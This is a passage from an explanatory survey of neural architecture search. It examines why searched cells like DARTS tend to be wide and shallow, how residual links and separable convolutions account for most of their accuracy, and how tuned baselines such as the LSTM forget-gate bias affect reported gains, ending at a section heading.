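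Three of the DARTS cell's four intermediate nodes read only from the inputs, and the fourth reads from one input and one intermediate node, so the cell's width is 3.5*c*. Its depth is 3 because the longest path runs from an input through two intermediate nodes to the output. If all four nodes read only from the inputs, the cell would have the largest possible width, 4*c*, and the smallest possible depth, 2. The AmoebaNet cell has width 4*c* and depth 4, but it has five intermediate nodes, so its largest possible width is 5*c* and its smallest possible depth is 2.

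| Cell | Search method | Intermediate nodes | Width | Depth | Widest and shallowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 5*c* | 2 | 5*c*, 2 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 5*c* | 2 | 5*c*, 2 |
| AmoebaNet | Evolution | 5 | 4*c* | 4 | 5*c*, 2 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 4 | 3.5*c* | 3 | 4*c*, 2 |
| SNAS | Gradient descent | 4 | 4*c* | 2 | 4*c*, 2 |

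All five cells are close to the maximum width. They are less consistently shallow, because AmoebaNet's depth of 4 is halfway between the minimum of 2 and the maximum of 6.

The widths are unlikely to be due to chance. If one picks each source at random from the inputs and earlier nodes, the average width is about 2.6*c* with four intermediate nodes and 2.9*c* with five. The maximum width occurs about once in 56 tries with four nodes and once in 506 with five. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) gives another example, the cell from the DARTS variant PC-DARTS, which has width 4*c* and depth 2.

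### Rewiring the cells and swapping their operations

All five searches scored their candidates before fully training them. The AmoebaNet search, for example, trained each one for only a few epochs, or passes through the training images. DARTS, ENAS and SNAS adjusted the design and the network's weights at the same time. Shu and colleagues therefore suspected that the chosen cells were simply the ones that learn fastest.

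To test this, they kept each cell's nodes and operations in their original order and replaced the source of every operation with a random earlier node. Each cell has hundreds or thousands of possible rewirings, so they sampled 13 for each of four cells (DARTS, ENAS, AmoebaNet and NASNet). None of the sampled variants was wider than its original cell, and only five, all from AmoebaNet, were shallower.

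Each network consisted of one cell stacked 20 times and was trained for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), which each have 50,000 small training images. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily on both datasets. Its wider, shallower variants learned faster than the narrower, deeper ones. The other searched cells also typically learned faster than their variants.

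The gap depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Shu and colleagues repeated the DARTS comparison at rates of 0.25 and 0.0025, ten times and one tenth of the usual 0.025. At the higher rate, one of the narrower, deeper variants failed to train on either data set, while the original cell learned quickly. At the lower rate, the differences were small, but the order was the same.

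A second experiment kept the connections and replaced every operation with a random one. The resulting networks differed in size by up to about 30%, yet nearly all of them learned at the same pace as the originals. The connections therefore seem to account for most of the difference in learning speed between cells. But the experiment can't separate the effects of width from those of depth, because wide cells are usually shallow.

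Larger changes to the operations do affect how fast a network learns. In *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues started with cells made entirely of convolutions and turned 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations into skip connections. Networks with more skip connections learned faster. This is compatible with the random-swap result, because choosing randomly among DARTS's seven operations gives a cell of eight operations about one skip connection on average, so the swaps would rarely have produced a cell with five (62.5%).

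### Smoother losses and less noisy gradients

Shu and colleagues next asked why wide, shallow cells learn faster. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, which is given by the gradient. This works best if the gradient changes gradually as the weights move, so that a good direction stays good for a while. It also helps if the gradient varies little between training images, because each step uses only a small batch of them.

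They examined the first property by drawing a contour map of the loss around each network's trained weights, *w**. They chose two random directions, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and computed the loss at *w** + *αw*₁ + *βw*₂ over a grid of *α* and *β*. The map for the original DARTS cell has a wide, smooth basin around the trained weights. The narrower, deeper variants have more irregular basins, and the basin of one of the deepest variants is narrow and steep.

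For the second property, they used the same kind of grid to plot how much the gradient varies between images. The area with low variance was largest for the original DARTS cell and shrank as the cells became narrower and deeper. Cells from the other searches gave similar results on both measures. Each map shows only two directions out of the millions in which the weights can move, so the maps illustrate the surface but don't measure its overall smoothness.

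### The convergence bound and the two theorems

The two properties appear in a known result about training. Let *f* be the loss, *f*₀ its starting value and *f*\* its lowest possible value. Let *L* be the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move (a smoother loss has a smaller *L*), and let *σ*² be a limit on the variance of the gradient. If training takes *N* steps at a fixed learning rate *γ* below 1/*L*, the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the steps, is at most

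2(*f*₀ − *f*\*)/(*γN*) + *γLσ*².

A small gradient means training has nearly settled. As training continues, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same. A smaller *L* or *σ*² lowers the second term, and a smaller *L* also allows a higher learning rate, which makes the first term shrink faster. This fits the experiment in which a deep variant failed at a learning rate that worked for the original cell.

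Shu and colleagues then compared the two extreme shapes mathematically. In the widest cell, each of *n* intermediate nodes applies its own matrix to the input, so node *i* computes *W*ᵢ*x*. In the narrowest cell, the nodes form a chain, so node *i* computes *W*ᵢ*W*ᵢ₋₁…*W*₁*x*. Let *λ*ᵢ be the largest factor by which *W*ᵢ can stretch a vector. Shu and colleagues call this the largest eigenvalue, though for a general matrix it is the largest singular value.

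The first theorem concerns smoothness. If *L*ᵢ is the smoothness constant for matrix *W*ᵢ in the widest cell, the constant in the narrowest cell is at most

*λ*₁*λ*₂…*λ*ᵢ₋₁ × *L*ᵢ.

Suppose four layers each have *λ* = 2. The factors multiplying *L*ᵢ are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the bound for the last layer is eight times larger in the chain. This is because the gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, and in the chain the three earlier layers have each stretched the last layer's input.

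The second theorem concerns the variance of the gradient. If the variance for *W*ᵢ is at most *σ*ᵢ² in the widest cell, then in the narrowest cell it is at most

*n* × Σ (*σ*ₖ*λ*₁*λ*₂…*λ*ₖ/*λ*ᵢ)², summed over *k* from *i* to *n*.

In the same example, with every *σ* equal to 1, the bound is 4 × (16/2)² = 256 for the last layer and 4 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 340 for the first. The corresponding bound in the widest cell is 1.

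The proofs rely on strong simplifications. The cells have one input instead of two, and all their operations are linear, without activation functions. The theorems compare only the two extremes, although most searched and rewired cells lie somewhere between them. The proofs also assume that the loss responds in the same way to each node's output in both cells, even though the outputs differ.

The direction of the result also depends on the matrices. If each *λ* were 0.5 instead of 2, the factor for the last layer would be 1/8, and the chain would have the better bound. Both theorems give upper limits, so they show that the chain can be much less smooth and much noisier, but don't prove that it is. The training curves are better evidence that wide cells learn faster, and the theorems offer a plausible reason.

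### Accuracy after full training

Shu and colleagues compared final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that some random variants beat the original cell in every case except AmoebaNet's. The best DARTS variant had width 2.5*c* and depth 3. The best ENAS variant, with width 2*c* and depth 6, was among the narrowest in the sample and as deep as a five-node cell can be. These results are weak evidence that the variants are better, because if all 14 networks were equally good, at least one of the 13 variants would beat the original 13 times out of 14. They do suggest that the searched cells are not clearly the best.

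They also rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. They trained the original and adapted networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table gives the test error in percent, first for the original network and then for the adapted one.

| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
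| AmoebaNet | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
| ENAS | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

The widest and shallowest versions did better on CIFAR-100 in all five cases, but worse on Tiny-ImageNet in all five and on CIFAR-10 in four.

The CIFAR-10 differences are probably too small to mean much, since none is larger than 0.19 percentage points. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 cells from the DARTS search space five times each on CIFAR-10, in smaller networks, and found an average standard deviation of 0.16 points. The other two columns are more consistent, but if the adaptation had no effect, all five cells would move in the same direction by chance about once in 16 times on each data set.

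The comparison also provides less evidence about width and depth than it seems to, because the normal cells of NASNet, ENAS and SNAS already had the greatest width and smallest depth, and rewiring could not change either. Any real effect in those rows must come from the reduction cells, which Shu and colleagues also rewired, or from which of the two inputs each node reads. The normal cells differ in shape only in the AmoebaNet and DARTS rows.

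Wide, shallow cells learn quickly, so they score well in a short proxy run. Their shape therefore explains why a search would select them, but doesn't show that they are the best cells available. Wan and colleagues interpret the study the same way, and attribute accuracy to residual links and separable convolutions instead. Shu and colleagues still consider wide, shallow cells a good starting point for new designs because they train reliably and reach competitive accuracy.

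### Later theory

Two later papers extend the theory to less simplified cells. Zhou and colleagues allow non-linear activations and compare a chain of nodes with a shallower cell that splits the same nodes into two branches. They prove that each training step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − *ηλ*/4, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* here depends on the cell's design. The shallower cell has the larger *λ*, so its guaranteed decrease in loss is faster. The proof still requires, among other things, very wide layers and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

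Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* that the shallowest arrangement does not always learn fastest. They compared three small networks, each with three trainable layers arranged in a chain, in parallel, or in a mixture of the two with skip connections. Their theory predicted that the mixture would learn fastest and the chain slowest. The networks followed that order when trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the chain had slightly overtaken the parallel network by the end of training.

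Wide, shallow cells may have advantages besides speed. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) scored 20,000 random cells from the DARTS space without training them. One score estimates how easily gradient descent can train a network, and the other estimates how complex a function the network can represent. Wide, shallow cells scored better on both. The scores are only rough guides to accuracy. In a different search space, where the accuracy of every design is known, their rank correlations with accuracy had magnitudes of 0.42 and 0.5.

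### Did searches choose these cells because they train fast?

Shu and colleagues showed that the chosen cells learn quickly, but they did not rerun the searches with longer training to see whether they would choose different cells. The closest test is in *DARTS without a Validation Set* (Fil, Ru and colleagues, 2021), and its result does not fit the explanation well.

DARTS starts with a large network in which every connection is a weighted mixture of all the possible operations. It adjusts the mixture by gradient descent to lower the loss on held-back images, then keeps the operations with the largest weights. Fil and colleagues changed the search to minimise the sum of the *training* losses over 100 steps, which is lowest for networks that learn fast. This search produced significantly deeper cells than ordinary DARTS. If a preference for fast learning produced shallow cells, they should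 have been at least as shallow.

Fil and colleagues suggest that the last step of DARTS, which turns the mixture into a single cell, may distort the cell's depth. If so, the depth may depend partly on this step, as well as on which designs train fast. This doubt applies less to the AmoebaNet search, which trained complete candidates one at a time and had no such step.

Another possible cause is that DARTS searches with a network of 8 cells but builds the final network from 20. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) had already reported the shallow connections in repeated DARTS runs, and proposed deepening the network during the search. But when Fil and colleagues ran ordinary DARTS with 20 cells from the start, it still produced the shallowest cells, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

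Searches that use other criteria can also find deeper cells. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* reports a best cell of width 3*c* and depth 4. Zhou and colleagues added a reward for long paths and a penalty on skip connections to DARTS, and reached a test error of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for the better version of DARTS. Some of that gain may come from having fewer skip connections. *BaLeNAS* (2021) also found deeper cells, by using a second measure alongside validation accuracy. It reports that shallow cells do well on small data sets but are less competitive on large ones.

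### How much depth matters, and how much short training distorts

Larger samples suggest that depth alone has a modest effect on accuracy. Zela and colleagues trained about 60,000 designs from the DARTS space and measured depth as Shu and colleagues had. Cells of every depth could reach high accuracy, though shallower ones did slightly better, and the best design's normal and reduction cells both had a depth of 4. They trained for only 100 epochs and note that longer training might help the deeper cells. In their data, DARTS generally produced normal cells deeper than its reduction cells, while an evolutionary search did the reverse. The preference for shallow normal cells may therefore be less universal than the five original examples suggest.

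Chen, Huang and colleagues found that designs at either extreme of depth or width tended to perform badly. They examined 15,625 designs from one small search space and 24,827 from five larger ones, using related measures that average over all the paths through a cell.

Shallow cells can still be much better in particular search spaces. In one small space without skip connections, Fil and colleagues found that ordinary DARTS chose very shallow cells and reached 93.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their modified search chose deep ones and reached 87.87%. Both sets of cells used mostly or only 3×3 convolutions, so depth probably accounts for most of the gap.

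Short training runs also vary in how much they distort a search. In *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the ranking of 15 designs after 10 epochs had a correlation of 0.721 with their ranking after 100, which is useful but could misjudge designs that learn slowly. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) compared searches that trained candidates for 5 epochs with searches that trained them fully, giving both the same total number of epochs. The short runs were less accurate but let the search try more designs. Full training eventually won on CIFAR-10, but the short runs did better throughout on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

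The settings of the short run matter too. *Accel-NASBench* (2024) tuned six training settings so that a run using less compute would rank designs in the same order as full training. The tuned run used 5.6 times less compute. In a validation test, its rank correlation with full training was 0.926, so it put about 96% of pairs of designs in the same order as full training did.

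## Statistics over thousands of cells: which parts affect accuracy

Shu and colleagues gave a reason why searches favour wide, shallow cells, but that shape is a poor guide to final accuracy. To find better guides, Wan and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of cells from the DARTS search space. They found that the good ones nearly always share two simple features. When they built random cells with those features and little else in common, the cells matched the best ones that search methods had produced.

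### A billion cells, about 50,000 of them trained

The figure of about a billion DARTS cells comes from counting the possible wirings and operations. The first intermediate node can only use the two cell inputs, the second can choose its pair of sources in three ways, the third in six and the fourth in ten, which makes 180 wirings. Each of the eight connections carries one of seven operations, so there are 180 × 7⁸, or about 1.04 billion, possible cells. Choosing the normal and reduction cells separately squares this number, giving about 10^18 networks.

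Wan and colleagues took their data from NAS-Bench-301, a collection of DARTS designs assembled by Zela and colleagues, who trained each one on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs as a small network of eight cells. About 24,000 of the designs came from random sampling and most of the rest from nine search methods. Wan and colleagues used the roughly 50,000 designs in the training portion and concentrated on the most accurate 5%.

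Even 50,000 designs are a tiny fraction of the space, and the analysis needed the accuracy of many cells that nobody had trained. Wan and colleagues estimated these with a predictor, a statistical model that estimates a design's accuracy from its description. Their predictor consists of many small decision trees. On designs outside its training data, it accounted for 83% of the variation in accuracy and ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of designs correctly.

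### Operation importance

An ablation study of Primer can restore whatever the original transformer had in place of each change. A DARTS cell has no original to go back to, so Wan and colleagues compared each operation with all its alternatives. If *α* is a cell and *y*(*α*) its accuracy, the operation importance of one of its operations is

*OI* = (1/*n*) × [*y*(*α*₁) + *y*(*α*₂) + … + *y*(*α*ₙ)] − *y*(*α*),

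where *α*₁ to *α*ₙ are the cell's neighbours. A neighbour differs from the cell only in this one operation, which either has a different type or takes its input from a different node. A score well below zero means that changing the operation usually makes the cell worse. A score well above zero means that almost anything else would be better.

In an invented example, a cell has a predicted accuracy of 94.50% and a skip connection into its third intermediate node. Six neighbours each replace the skip connection with one of the other six operations, and their accuracies average 94.05%. Two more keep the skip connection but take its input from one of the two earlier nodes that the third node does not already use, and they average 94.45%. The mean over all eight is 94.15%, so the skip connection scores −0.35 points, well past the 0.1 points needed to count as important. A convolution elsewhere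 in the cell whose neighbours average 94.46% scores −0.04 points and does not count as important.

A score near zero means that the *choice* of operation makes little difference. The cell could still do worse with no operation there, since the alternatives may all be equally useful. The score measures the effect of changing one operation at a time, so, like an ablation study, it can miss interchangeable parts.

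### Redundant operations and redundant cells

Wan and colleagues therefore also tested removing several operations at once. They picked 30 designs at random from the top 5% and ranked the 16 operations in each, eight from the normal cell and eight from the reduction cell, by importance. They then disabled more and more of them, retraining from scratch each time, until half were left. When they started with the least important, accuracy did not fall significantly until they had disabled about six. Disabling almost half of the operations in this order did about as much damage as disabling the two most important ones. When they started with the most important, accuracy dropped quickly and some networks failed to train at all.

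All of these networks were trained rather than scored by the predictor, which can't handle cells with missing operations. The result also addresses the concern that the low-scoring operations are interchangeable, at least for the first few removals. If these operations had been compensating for one another, removing several at once should have lowered accuracy sooner.

The reduction cell mattered much less than the normal cell. In another 30 designs, Wan and colleagues replaced the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell and saw no significant change in accuracy, but replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell did change it significantly. Filling either cell entirely with skip connections reduced accuracy, though much less for the reduction cell. A network therefore needs a reasonable reduction cell, but gains little from a separate search for one. One likely reason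 is that each network has only two reduction cells. Dropping the separate search would shrink the search space from about 10^18 networks to a billion.

In good normal cells, nearly all the important operations belonged to three of the seven types: the skip connection and the 3×3 and 5×5 separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. The other four types were two kinds of pooling, which summarises small patches of the image, and two dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps. Good normal cells seldom contained these four, and when they did, the choice was almost never important.

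Separable convolutions were very common in good cells, but individually they often scored low, apparently because a cell needs several of them and their exact positions matter little. How much a skip connection helped depended heavily on its position. Skip connections helped when they formed a residual link, a shortcut that carries a cell's input past one or more operations and adds it back in further on, but were of little use elsewhere. Zela and colleagues had already noticed that two or three skip connections in the normal cell tend to help and that many skip or pooling operations hurt.

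The worst 5% of designs contained many pooling operations, which reduced their accuracy. Wan and colleagues suspect that pooling inside cells is redundant because the fixed skeleton around the cells already pools the image between them. If so, pooling there might be useful in a network with a different skeleton.

### Counting recurring patterns

Scores for single operations can't show which combinations recur, so Wan and colleagues used frequent subgraph mining, a method for finding small patterns that appear in many graphs. They represented each top cell as a graph, with nodes joined by labelled operations, and removed every operation that had not counted as important. A program then listed each pattern that appeared in at least 5% of the remaining fragments.

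Simple patterns will always top such a list because they are common in all cells. A single 3×3 separable convolution, for example, appears in a great many of them. To correct for this, the researchers took random fragments of the same cells, with the same number of operations, and divided each pattern's frequency in the important fragments by its frequency in the random ones. Suppose a single convolution appears in 80% of the important fragments and 64% of the random ones, a ratio of only 1.25. If a triangle of two convolutions and a skip connection appears in 30% and 5%, its ratio is 6, so it is more informative even though it is rarer.

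Almost all the patterns with the highest ratios combined a residual link from one or both of the cell's inputs with one or more separable convolutions. Residual links appeared in 98.5% of the top designs, but would appear in about half of randomly sampled cells. The same combination appeared in the important parts of six recently published cells, most of which came from search methods that had not contributed to the data.

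Residual links and separable convolutions had both already appeared in hand-designed networks. Residual links are the defining feature of ResNet, and Xception combines them with separable convolutions. Cells that looked very different differed mostly in parts that did not affect accuracy.

Exact pattern counting works here because the cells are small. In *GraDE*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that exact counting becomes infeasible as patterns grow, and that the usual alternative, sampling fragments, misses many large patterns. They trained a generative model to estimate how typical a pattern is, and the large patterns found this way had up to 30 times the median frequency of those found by sampling. Repeating the analysis on whole networks instead of cells would require a similar method.

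### Random cells that obey two rules

The next test was whether the recurring pattern is sufficient. Wan and colleagues wrote it down as two rules:

- The cell must have a residual link. In practice, they ran skip connections from both inputs to the first intermediate node.
- Every other operation must be a 3×3 or 5×5 separable convolution.

Everything else was chosen at random. The rules fix the first node and leave two options for each of six operations. With the 180 wirings, that allows 180 × 2⁶ = 11,520 cells, about one in 90,000 of the original billion.

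The researchers sampled 100 designs that followed both rules. Their mean predicted error was 5.24%, and fewer than 1% of the NAS-Bench-301 designs had a lower error. The worst of them, at 5.46%, would still have been in the top 5%. The researchers trained 30 of the designs to check the predictions, and the real errors also fell in a narrow range close to those of the best searched cells. Applying only one of the rules narrowed the range less.

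Results from small networks trained for 100 epochs may not hold for larger ones, so Wan and colleagues took two of the random cells, with different widths and depths, and stacked each 20 times. After 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, their errors were 2.27% and 2.29%, while nine published cells retrained the same way had errors from 2.27% to 2.92%. On ImageNet, the two random cells had errors of 24.4% and 23.9%, against 24.0% to 27.3% for nine published results, three of which came from searches run on ImageNet itself. The ImageNet comparison is looser because retraining required too much compute, so the published figures come from the original papers. The two random networks were also slightly larger, with 5.7 million parameters against 4.3 to 5.6 million.

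Wan and colleagues also edited the nine published cells to fit the rules. They replaced operations of the wrong type, added residual links where there were none, and always replaced the reduction cell with a copy of the normal one. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test error in percent.

| Published cell | Original | Edited | Edits to the normal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 2.44 | 2.36 | 1 |
| BANANAS | 2.39 | 2.42 | 1 |
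| DrNAS | 2.27 | 2.31 | 1 |
| GAEA | 2.31 | 2.18 | 0 |
| NAS-BOWL | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2 |
| NoisyDARTS | 2.57 | 2.42 | 4 |
| DARTS-PT | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2 |
| SDARTS-PT | 2.46 | 2.36 | 4 |
| SGAS-PT | 2.92 | 2.48 | 3 |

Six of the nine cells improved, but this is weak evidence that the edits help. If the edits had no effect, six or more would improve by chance about one time in four. Most of the changes in accuracy are also close to the variation between runs, which Wan and colleagues put at 0.05 to 0.1 points. The clear exception is SGAS-PT, which was the least accurate of the nine before the edits. Some of its improvement may come from an increase in size, since a separable convolution has weights and a skip connection has none. The safer conclusion is that the edits removed whatever was distinctive about the operation types and reduction cells in these nine designs, which come from seven papers,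 without harming accuracy.

### Why building from the rule is stronger evidence

Removing a part from a good design can show that the part matters there, but not that it is enough on its own, because the rest of the design is still present and may be contributing in ways nobody has noticed.

Everything else in the random cells was chosen at random. If high accuracy also depended on some unnoticed feature of the wiring, most of these cells would have lacked it and done badly. They also played no part in finding the pattern, so the test made a prediction that could have failed. A whole population of cells passed it. Primer-EZ passed a similar test when it kept Primer's gain with only two changes, but that was a single design built on a transformer that already worked.

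The test doesn't show that the rules are necessary, and Wan and colleagues accept that good cells of another kind may exist. It also can't detect the contribution of anything all the cells share, such as the skeleton or the training recipe.

*Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) applied the same logic to hand-designed image networks. It compared the errors of populations of networks sampled with and without a given rule, rather than looking for one best network. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), errors did not increase when every stage of the network had to share one setting for its internal narrowing and another for the grouping of its channels. Making later stages wider and deeper than earlier ones improved the population. The resulting family, RegNet, is simpler than the original and has a higher proportion of good networks. Its rules also held for larger networks.

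Mills, Han and colleagues (2024) automate more of this process in *Building Optimal Neural Architectures using Interpretable Knowledge*. Their program learns an importance score for each module from a fairly small set of evaluated networks. It then builds new networks from the high-scoring modules or narrows the search to them. The resulting networks beat both the evaluated networks and those found by ordinary search.

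### Accuracy and training speed depend on different features

The two-rule and wide-and-shallow results concern different properties of a searched cell. Shu and colleagues studied how fast cells learn, and Wan and colleagues studied how accurate they are once trained.

Random rewiring changed how fast a cell learned, while random swaps of its operations barely did. Accuracy depended heavily on the types of operation, but most of the wiring could be random as long as the residual link was in place. Random cells with the residual link and separable convolutions did well even though they varied widely in width and depth. Someone reducing a searched cell for use in a fully trained network can therefore keep those two features and ignore the cell's overall shape.

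The separation is imperfect because the accuracies in NAS-Bench-301 come from 100 epochs of training, not 600, and may still be slightly biased towards networks that learn quickly. Only the larger networks avoid this problem, and just two of them were built from random cells.

### How far to trust the predictor

Operation importance depends on predicted accuracies for neighbouring cells that nobody trained. Zela and colleagues tested their predictors on 500 cells with five training runs each, giving the predictors only the first run. The type that Wan and colleagues used differed from the average of the other four runs by 0.15 points, about as much as the first run did (0.14). This error is larger than the 0.1-point threshold for importance. Averaging over neighbours cancels some of it, but an error in the original cell's predicted accuracy doesn't cancel and shifts the scores of all its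 operations together. The label "important" is therefore unreliable for a single operation near the threshold.

The main findings are more reliable, because Wan and colleagues confirmed each of them by training real networks. They also repeated the analysis with a different predictor, trained on only 200 designs, and most of the findings reappeared. This suggests that the method could be applied to new search spaces with little computation. However, the accuracies of those 200 designs were predictions from the first predictor, so the repeated analysis is not an independent check.

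In a small enough search space, researchers can train every cell and do not need a predictor. NAS-Bench-201 gives training results on three data sets for all 15,625 cells in its space, each with six operations. Wan and colleagues adapted their two rules to this space: a skip connection straight from the cell's input to its output, and convolutions everywhere else. The best cell on each data set obeys both rules, although only 2⁵ = 32 cells, 0.2% of the space, do so. Wan and colleagues found all three by sampling 50 cells, but that is a large sample when the rules allow only 32. The skip connection did not help significantly by itself in this space.

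In *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023), Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre examined this space and two others in which every design had been trained. Convolutions again had the largest effect. They made up 77% of the operations in the top cells of NAS-Bench-201 and 84% in the ten best cells of NAS-Bench-101. The best of the roughly 423,000 cells in NAS-Bench-101 used only 3×3 convolutions.

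The averages in their figures can also mislead. On CIFAR-10, most of the very best NAS-Bench-201 cells have a skip connection on the direct path from input to output, even though cells with one there have a mean accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 88.3% for cells with a 3×3 convolution there. A skip connection helps when there are convolutions around it, and the 85.3% average includes many cells where there aren't.

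### The rules change with the task

The third space that Lopes and colleagues studied, TransNAS-Bench-101, covers seven vision tasks. In six of them, 3×3 convolutions did best on average. In the seventh, autoencoding, a network has to reproduce an image from a compressed form, and skip connections did best in every position. In the direct path, for example, they gave a mean similarity to the target image of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for 3×3 convolutions. Filling the rest of the cell with convolutions would therefore have been a poor rule for this task.

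*Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It described each cell by properties that anyone could count by hand, such as how often each operation appears, how many connections a node has, and the shortest path from input to output using only certain operations. A simple model predicted accuracy better from these properties than from the quick scores that researchers often use to judge networks without training them. Some of those scores measured little more than the number of convolutions.

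The most informative counts differed between tasks. For autoencoding, the best predictor was the shortest path made only of skip connections, while for scene recognition the number of connections at each node mattered more. The most informative counts also differed between search spaces for the same task, CIFAR-10. The two rules of Wan and colleagues are therefore best understood as describing what works for classifying images with cells of this kind in this skeleton.

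### A narrow search space makes reduction easy

Two short rules can stand in for the output of many elaborate searches largely because of how people designed the search space. They chose its seven operations because these had already proved useful in hand-made networks, and they fixed the skeleton that stacks the cells, widens the channels and pools the image. Any cell a search returns is therefore a rearrangement of familiar parts, and the ones that affect accuracy already have names.

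Accuracy also varies little between designs. The accuracies in the NAS-Bench-301 training data have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, and Lopes and colleagues found that designs in the fully trained spaces clustered near the top of the range. When most designs are good, a rule that avoids the few bad choices will get close to the best accuracy.

Wan and colleagues doubt that the DARTS space, despite its nominal size, contains good designs that go beyond what people already knew. *Neural Architecture Search* likewise warns that searching only for cells makes highly novel designs hard to find. The criticism applies to a lot of research, since 19 of the 24 recent conference papers on search methods that Wan and colleagues surveyed reported major results in cell spaces of this type, and 14 reported results only in such spaces.

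The ease of reducing DARTS designs is therefore weak evidence that designs from broader spaces will reduce as easily. Primer came from a broader space, and its program contained things that no engineer would have listed as options, such as a ReLU with a floor of −0.57. It still reduced to two changes, but So and colleagues first had to work out which changes to test, because they had no predefined list of candidates like the one in the DARTS space.

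A broad search space doesn't guarantee unfamiliar designs either. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to assemble sequence models from scratch out of parts such as matrix multiplications and permutations. The designs differed greatly in detail, but all of them moved information between positions with some form of attention. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. Their grammar offered few alternatives, since only attention-like products and convolutions could move information between positions.

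Woehrle and colleagues also raise the possibility of confirmation bias. They recognised several familiar constructs in the designs, but wonder whether they would have noticed them without already knowing that they were important. The same doubt applies to anyone who sees a ResNet in a searched cell. Wan and colleagues answered it well by turning what they saw into rules and finding that random cells built from those rules worked. Woehrle and colleagues did not run such a test, so their list of familiar features describes the designs but does not yet explain why they work.

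## Tuned baselines: when the gain lies outside the discovered design

The studies described so far look for the source of a gain inside the discovered design, but some of the gain may come from comparing that design with a poorly tuned baseline. A network's performance also depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers often tune these carefully for a new design but reuse old values for the baseline. If the old design performs as well after equally careful tuning, the simplest reduction is to go back to it.

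Comparing a new design with a tuned baseline shows how much of the gain depends on the design, but not which parts of it matter, because the comparison tests the whole design at once. If an advantage remains, identifying the parts responsible requires an ablation or insertion study.

### A better starting value for the LSTM

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), updates its memory *c* by

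*c*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) · *c*(*t* − 1) + new content.

The forget gate *f*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives each step. The network computes it from a weighted sum plus a learned constant, the bias. If training begins with small random weights and no bias, the gate starts near 0.5, so about 0.1% of the memory survives ten steps. With a bias of 1, the gate starts near 0.73 and about 4% survives. The training signal passed backwards through the steps shrinks at the same rate, so the lower starting value makes it hard for the network to learn connections between distant events.

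Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, ran an evolutionary search for a recurrent network design better than the LSTM. The search started from the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler design from 2014, and evaluated 10,000 designs. About 1,000 passed an easy memory test, and the search tried each of these with 220 hyperparameter settings on average, which is more tuning than all but a few searches do.

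The search scored designs on three tasks: adding and subtracting numbers with distracting characters mixed in, predicting the next character of artificial XML, and predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The table gives accuracy on the first two. The last column gives perplexity on Penn Treebank for larger models trained with dropout, which the search did not use. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising the data.

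| Design | Arithmetic (%) | XML (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |
| First searched design | 92.1 | 47.5 | 94.6 |
| Second searched design | 89.7 | 47.3 | 90.2 |
| Third searched design | 90.7 | 46.5 | 89.5 |

The bias closes the gap between the LSTM and the GRU on arithmetic, but on XML it makes up only 2.0 of the 3.5 points, so Jozefowicz and colleagues' conclusion that it closes the gap is too broad. It makes up about a third of the LSTM's gap to the first searched design on arithmetic and two fifths on XML. On Penn Treebank with dropout, even the ordinary LSTM beats the GRU and all three searched designs by at least eight points.

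The paper that introduced the forget gate recommended the bias in 2000. The bias did not come from the search, and many practitioners didn't know about it. The gate itself is essential for some tasks. Removing it lowers the LSTM's accuracy on arithmetic from 89.2% to 29.3%, while removing the LSTM's output gate lowers it only to 86.7%.

### Retuned LSTMs against a searched cell

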